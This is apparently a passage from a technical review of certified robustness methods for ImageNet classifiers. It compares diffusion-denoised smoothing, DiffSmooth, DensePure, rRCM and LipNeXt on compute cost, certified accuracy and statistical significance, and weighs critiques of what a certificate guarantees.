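Pre-training ran for 600,000 steps of 4,096 images each, a total of 2.46 billion images or about 1,900 epochs of ImageNet. Fine-tuning took another 150 epochs for each noise level. Lei and colleagues don't report the GPU time, but the number of network passes and the certification speed allow a rough estimate for the 90-million-parameter model.

In pre-training, each image needs four forward passes through the network and two backward passes to update the parameters. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so each image takes about as long as eight forward passes. In fine-tuning, each image needs one forward and one backward pass, which together take about as long as three forward passes. The totals below are based on 0.6 milliseconds per forward pass.

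| Stage | Images | Forward passes or equivalent | A800 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2.46 billion | 19.7 billion | 3,280 |
| Fine-tuning, one noise level | 192 million | 577 million | 96 |
| Total | 2.65 billion | 20.2 billion | 3,370 |

Each certificate then saves 232 − 6 = 226 seconds compared with DDS. The number of certificates needed to recover the training time is

3,370 hours × 3,600 ÷ 226 seconds ≈ 54,000.

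The break-even point is close to the size of ImageNet's validation set, so training rRCM takes about as much GPU time as certifying those 50,000 images once with DDS. Fine-tuning for all three usual noise levels raises the break-even point only to about 57,000 images.

The estimate assumes that training passes run as fast as certification passes, with no time lost to loading images or exchanging data between GPUs. It also leaves out failed runs and the search for good settings. If training ran at half that speed, the break-even point would double to about 107,000 certificates. If instead both methods drew 1,000 noise samples per image rather than 10,000, each certificate would save a tenth as much time, and the break-even point would be about 540,000.

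The larger model would have to certify more images before the compute saved at prediction time matched the compute used in training. If its running time grows in proportion to its parameter count and it trains for the same number of steps, each certificate takes about 12 seconds and the two amounts match after about 110,000 images.

The calculation counts no training compute for the networks in DDS because other people have already trained them. Training a comparable diffusion model took 916 V100-days, or about 22,000 GPU-hours on an older and slower processor, so rRCM probably needs less training in total than DDS did. Someone who already has a pre-trained rRCM model, as DDS users already have their networks, needs only the 96 hours of fine-tuning. The compute saved on about 1,500 certificates would offset that.

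Training from scratch isn't worthwhile for a single research paper. Certifying 1,000 images at three noise levels requires 3,000 certificates, and it would take about 19 such evaluations to save as much compute time as the training uses. A service that certifies a million photographs a day, with 10,000 noise samples each, would need about 2,700 A800s with DDS and about 70 with rRCM, so it would recover the training compute in under an hour and a half of operation. If the service only needed labels, at 100 noise samples per photograph, recovering the training compute would take five or six days.

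In exchange, users give up some of the flexibility of DDS. Adapting rRCM to a new noise level takes about 96 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, whereas DDS only needs a different timestep. Changing the network architecture means repeating rRCM's pre-training.

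## How much certified accuracy does the extra compute buy?

Extra compute has raised certified accuracy less than a better classifier has. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, DDS's certified accuracy is ten points higher with BEiT-large than with a 90-million-parameter transformer, while the time per certificate rises from about four minutes to at most eight. DensePure runs the denoiser 400 times per noise sample but shows no clear gain over DiffSmooth, which runs it once. The denoiser does add accuracy, but mainly when the classifier has also learned to handle noise.

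### The main results side by side

For each radius, the table gives the best result over the noise levels tested. Zhang and colleagues ran the ResNet-50 systems, the noise-trained BEiT-large, and DiffSmooth with BEiT-large. Lei and colleagues ran rRCM and every system that uses the 90-million-parameter transformer (ViT-90M). Times marked "est." are extrapolations from the A800 measurements.

| Method | Classifier | N | Denoiser passes | Time per certificate | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | Test images |
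|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained, no denoiser | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 0 | 11 s, A6000 | 48.6% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 18.4% | 500 |
| DDS | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.4 min, A6000 | 49.0% | 33.0% | 22.2% | 17.4% | 500 |
| DiffSmooth, m = 21 | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12.9 min, A6000 | 57.8% | 44.2% | 36.8% | 28.6% | 500 |
| DDS | ViT-90M | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.9 min, A800 | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% | 500 |
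| DiffSmooth, m = 15 | ViT-90M | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5.6 min, A800 | 62.2% | 36.4% | 28.2% | 21.6% | 500 |
| DensePure, K = 5, b = 5 | ViT-90M | 10,000 | 250,000 | 52 min, A800 | 64.6% | 38.4% | 23.0% | 18.4% | 500 |
| rRCM, 90M | None needed | 10,000 | 0 | 6 s, A800 | 62.6% | 45.2% | 33.8% | 27.0% | 500 |
| rRCM, 177M | None needed | 100,000 | 0 | 1.7 min, A800 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 500 |
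| Noise-trained, no denoiser | BEiT-large | 10,000 | 0 | 18 s, A800 (est.) | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 500 |
| DDS, original paper | BEiT-large | 10,000 | 10,000 | 7.8 min, A100 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 1,000 |
| DDS, run by Xiao and colleagues | BEiT-large | 10,000 | 10,000 | Not reported | 74.0% | 59.8% | 47.0% | 31.0% | 500 |
| DiffSmooth, m = 5 | BEiT-large | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 min, A800 (est.) | 75.6% | 60.0% | 40.1% | 34.9% | 500 |
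| DiffSmooth, m = 21 | BEiT-large | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 min, A800 (est.) | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 500 |
| DensePure, K = 40, b = 10 | BEiT-large | 10,000 | 4,000,000 | 14–26 h, A800 (est.) | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 500 |

The A100 time assumes that the published latency covers a batch of 32 images.

### What the denoiser adds

DDS compares least favorably in the first two rows. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images classifies 10,000 noise samples in 11 seconds. Putting a diffusion model in front of an unmodified ResNet-50 raises the time to 9.4 minutes. Certified accuracy is 0.4 points higher at radius 0.5 but 1 to 4 points lower at the larger radii.

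BEiT-large shows the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on noisy photographs for 30 epochs at each noise level and certified it without a diffusion model. Its certified accuracy was within 2.5 points of the original DDS result at all four radii, slightly lower at the two smaller radii and slightly higher at the two larger. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different test images and the original DDS classifier reportedly worked at a higher resolution.

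The share of the 2022 advance that came from the classifier therefore depends on the baseline. DDS beat the best earlier classifiers trained for smoothing by 14.1 points at radius 0.5 and 9.7 at radius 1.0. The noise-trained BEiT-large beats those same classifiers by 13.2 and 7.2 points without a denoiser, so BEiT's size and extra pretraining can explain most of DDS's lead over them.

The diffusion model accounts for a little under half of the gain in certified accuracy over the custom denoisers of 2020, and the change of classifier accounts for the rest. At radius 0.5, a ResNet-50 scored 33% with a custom denoiser and 49.0% with the diffusion model. Replacing the ResNet-50 with BEiT-large raised the score to 71.1%. The new denoiser therefore added about 16 points and the new classifier about 22. At radius 1.0, they added 19 and 21 points. The split might differ if the classifier were replaced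 before the denoiser.

Defenders of DDS usually point out that it needs no fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues used one unmodified BEiT at every noise level, while the approach without a denoiser needs a separate 305-million-parameter network for each. This is a strong advantage for someone who can't retrain the classifier, such as a customer of a commercial image-recognition service, or who needs only a few certificates. It matters little to anyone who certifies images in bulk, because fine-tuning takes little compute compared with certification. If one pass through BEiT-large takes about 1.8 milliseconds on an A800 and each training image takes as long as three passes, 30 epochs take about 60 GPU-hours. Dropping the denoiser saves nearly four minutes per certificate, so the time saved exceeds the time spent on fine-tuning after roughly 900 certificates at that noise level.

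A diffusion model and noise training work better together than either does alone. Adding DiffSmooth to the noise-trained BEiT-large raised certified accuracy by 7.0, 11.4, 14.6 and 5.6 percentage points at the four radii. This comparison best isolates the denoiser's contribution, because the classifier and the number of noise samples stay the same. However, DiffSmooth's results were chosen from nine settings, and those for the classifier alone from three. The DiffSmooth paper's abstract reports a larger gain at radius 1.5, from 36.0% to 53.0%, but its table gives the starting point as 38.4%.

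The ResNet-50 times are measured. DiffSmooth adds 7 to 11 points of certified accuracy and nearly 13 minutes per certificate. With 500 noise samples and 20 local votes, it still adds about 5 to 7 points, and each certificate takes about 38 seconds instead of 11.

Better training can provide some of the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained with SmoothAdv, which uses adversarial examples built for the smoothed classifier. Without a denoiser, its certified accuracy was 52.6%, 42.2%, 34.6% and 25.2% at the four radii, higher than DDS with an ordinary ResNet-50 at each one. Adding DiffSmooth raised this accuracy by only 5.0 to 6.6 points.

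### What the classifier adds

With the same denoising procedure, replacing the ResNet-50 with the 90-million-parameter transformer raises DDS's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 12 points, and moving to BEiT-large adds another 10. The transformer and BEiT-large differ by only about 7 points in accuracy on ordinary photographs, but by 13 points in certified accuracy at radius 1.0.

A classifier's ordinary accuracy alone doesn't predict its certified accuracy. The transformer Jeong and Shin used for their cascade has 85.2% ordinary accuracy, nearly 4 points more than the one Lei and colleagues used, yet DDS had almost the same certified accuracy with both at radius 0.5 (61.4% and 61.0%). How well a classifier labels blurry denoised images seems to matter too.

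Whether a method beats DDS therefore depends on which classifier DDS is allowed to use. The 90-million-parameter rRCM is 1.6 points ahead of the DDS version that Lei and colleagues ran, but 8.5 points behind the original. The 177-million-parameter rRCM, with ten times as many noise samples, is still behind the original by 7.1 points at radius 0.5 and 3.1 points at radius 1.0, but it is ahead by 1.9 points at radius 1.5 and 3.1 points at radius 2.0.

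Lei and colleagues' choice was reasonable, since they gave DDS a classifier with as many parameters as their own network, whereas BEiT-large has more than three times as many and was trained on far more photographs. But the main advantage of DDS is that users can choose the best classifier available. With classifiers of equal size, rRCM has higher certified accuracy than DDS, most clearly at the larger radii. The systems in the table that use BEiT-large have the highest certified accuracy at every radius.

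rRCM may also improve with size. With 100,000 noise samples, going from 90 million to 177 million parameters added 1.0 point at radius 0.5 and about 5 at each larger radius, and Lei and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

Extra denoising can partly make up for a weak classifier. With a Wide-ResNet at σ = 0.25, Xiao and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 48% with DDS to 61% with DensePure. In their ImageNet table, DensePure with this network reaches 72% at radius 0.25, below the 76% for DDS with BEiT, although they write that it beats DDS with BEiT on ImageNet. Where a stronger classifier is available, switching to it takes far less GPU time than voting over many denoising chains.

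### Which gaps are larger than chance?

For a score p measured on n test images, the 95% margin of sampling error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 60% on 500 images has a margin of error of 4.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 56% to 64%. The margin is 3.0 points with 1,000 images and 9.6 with 100. When two methods run on different sets of 500 images, the gap between two scores near 60% has a margin of about 6 points, because both scores have sampling error.

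The next table shows the results of this test for the main comparisons. Each number is the first system's lead in percentage points, and bold marks a lead larger than the 95% margin for separate sets of images.

| Comparison | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | Same study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS with BEiT-large over DDS with ViT-90M | **+10.1** | **+12.9** | **+10.1** | **+8.3** | No |
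| Noise-trained BEiT-large over original DDS | −0.9 | −2.5 | +0.3 | +2.5 | No |
| DiffSmooth over noise-trained BEiT-large | **+7.0** | **+11.4** | **+14.6** | +5.6 | Yes |
| DensePure over DDS, BEiT-large | +3.8 | **+7.2** | **+7.6** | **+11.2** | Yes |
| DensePure over DiffSmooth, BEiT-large | +0.6 | +3.8 | +1.6 | +4.6 | No |
| DensePure, five votes, over DDS, ViT-90M | +3.6 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 | Yes |
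| DiffSmooth, 15 votes, over DDS, ViT-90M | +1.2 | −5.0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | Yes |
| rRCM, 90M, over DDS, ViT-90M | +1.6 | +3.8 | **+5.8** | **+5.8** | Yes |

DensePure has higher certified accuracy than DiffSmooth at every radius, but chance could explain each difference, and DiffSmooth takes about a hundredth of the time.

This test is too strict for methods that ran on the same images. The comparison should count only the images that exactly one of the two methods certifies. rRCM's lead of 1.6 points over DDS at radius 0.5 is 8 images out of 500. If the methods disagreed on only those 8, all in rRCM's favour, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The same lead could also come from 50 disagreements split 29 to 21, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The published tables give only totals, so readers can't tell how many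 images the methods disagreed on.

The same reasoning supports DensePure's 3.8-point lead over DDS at radius 0.5, which amounts to 19 of the 500 images. That lead is unlikely to be due to chance if the two methods disagreed on fewer than about 94 images, which is plausible because they share a classifier and a diffusion model.

Even large gains are uncertain when the test set is very small. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* reports a 12-point gain at radius 0.5 from worst-case fine-tuning, measured on 100 images. That is just within the margin of error for a comparison between two separate sets of 100 images, although a comparison on the same images would probably confirm the gain.

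Scores also differ between papers for reasons other than sampling error. With BEiT-large at σ = 0.5, DDS scored 47.0% at radius 1.5 when Xiao and colleagues ran it, but 34.8% when Sun and colleagues did. That gap is about twice the margin of error for comparing two sets of 500 images, so the implementations or the choice of images must differ.

Shared code and hardware would remove much of this uncertainty. Cullen and colleagues point to VNN-COMP, a competition in which exact verification methods run in a common computing environment. The competition does not cover randomized smoothing or the single-pass networks described next.

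### Networks that certify in a single pass

The network in *LipNeXt* (2026) gives both a label and a certificate in one pass, without sampling, because it is 1-Lipschitz by design. This means that a change to the image can move the output by no more than the ℓ2 norm of that change. Suppose a two-class network picks the class by the sign of its score, and the score is 0.8. No change with a norm below 0.8 can bring the score to zero, so the certified radius is 0.8. With more classes, the network computes a radius for the top class against each other class and takes the smallest.

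Building an accurate network with this property is difficult. The sensitivity of a whole network is at most the product of the sensitivities of its layers, but that bound is usually too loose to be useful. The bound is tight when every layer preserves lengths, as an orthogonal matrix does by rotating or reflecting its input without stretching it. Convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring parts of an image, generally do not preserve lengths. The paper proves that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, does so only if it has a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1, in which case it only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix them with the rest.

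This design allowed networks of one and two billion parameters, while most earlier networks had at most 32 million. The ImageNet results come from models trained separately for each radius.

| LipNeXt on ImageNet | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, radius 36/255 (0.14) | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| 2 billion parameters, radius 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 billion parameters, radius 1.0 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
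| 2 billion parameters, radius 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1.0, the larger model is 8 points ahead of the best earlier network of this kind. At the smaller radius, it is only half a point ahead of BRONet, an earlier network trained on additional images from a diffusion model.

LipNeXt needs far less compute than DDS to certify images. Training its two-billion-parameter model takes 17.8 minutes per epoch on eight H100 GPUs. A certificate requires one forward pass, which would take about 2 milliseconds on an H100 if a training step takes as long as three forward passes. At that rate, one H100 could certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in about two minutes, compared with 3,200 GPU-hours for DDS on an A800, a slower processor.

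LipNeXt also has clearly lower certified accuracy. The noise-trained ResNet-50 certifies 37.0% at radius 1.0, nearly 15 points more than LipNeXt, in 11 seconds on an A6000. At radius 0.5 it certifies 48.6%, which is more than LipNeXt certifies at radius 0.14.

Larger networks alone would close this gap slowly. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, each doubling of LipNeXt's width quadrupled its parameters and added 3 to 4 points of certified accuracy at radius 1.0. If the full dataset followed the same trend, matching the noise-trained ResNet-50 would take roughly 200 times as many parameters.

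The two approaches are much closer on CIFAR-10. A 512-million-parameter LipNeXt trained with extra images from a diffusion model reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy, compared with 88.1% for DDS at its weakest noise level. LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 68.6% at radius 0.28 and 55.8% at radius 0.42, about 6 and 11 points below DDS when interpolating between the published DDS figures. The diffusion model generates the extra images once, before training, so it adds nothing to the time per certificate.

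*LipNeXt* objects that smoothing takes too much compute. Running the noise samples in parallel, as Cullen and colleagues suggest, partly answers this objection. A hundred A800s could produce a DDS certificate in under three seconds, but the total GPU time would stay the same.

The paper's other objection, the 0.1% chance of error, matters more as the number of certificates grows. A million certificates could include up to 1,000 with too large a radius, although most of these would overstate it only slightly. LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error, but they are valid only if the weight matrices are orthogonal. Training uses an approximation that lets small errors build up, so the method restores orthogonality at the end of every epoch.

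### What is a certificate worth?

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certified guarantees, however little compute they take to produce, may provide "more security theater than actual security".

Their central argument is that an image can receive a certificate even after an attacker has altered it. An attacker who isn't limited to the certified radius can move a photograph of a dog well into the region labelled "cat". The smoothed classifier then labels it "cat" by a large majority, and the certificate measures the distance back to the correct label. Academic tests don't reveal this problem because the researchers know the true labels.

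They add that published radii can help an attacker by showing which nearby images are not worth searching. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

The third argument is that an ℓ2 certificate covers only very small changes when an attacker can alter every pixel value. The change it allows to every value at once is the certified radius divided by the square root of the number of values, which is about 388 for a standard ImageNet input. Covering an invisible one-step change (1/255) to every value therefore requires a radius of about 1.5. At that radius, the original DDS certifies 38.1% of images and DensePure 54.6%. Even the largest radius that 10,000 noise samples can certify at σ = 1.0 covers only about two steps.

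Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none, and they answer that the word "guarantee" can lead users to neglect other defences. The second is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who understand their limits. They answer that people without that knowledge will rely on the results as the technology spreads.

A stronger reply is that the certificate for a received image can also cover the original, because distance is the same in both directions. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.5, every image within that distance gets the same label, including the original if an attacker moved it by less than 0.5. We can't tell from the certificate whether an attack took place, but we can tell that no attack smaller than 0.5 changed the label. If the test images are representative, certified accuracy at a given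 radius is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that radius.

Publishing the radii is also a limited concern. The proof holds inside the radius even against an attacker who knows everything about the model. Knowing the radius may speed up a search for adversarial examples outside it, but an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the radius anyway.

These replies all depend on the attacker staying within a small ℓ2 distance. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds in that case, so the disagreement is about how often attackers face such a limit. An attacker who can rotate a picture or visibly alter part of it doesn't face one. More noise samples or denoiser passes can certify more images at a given radius, but they don't extend the guarantee to those attacks.
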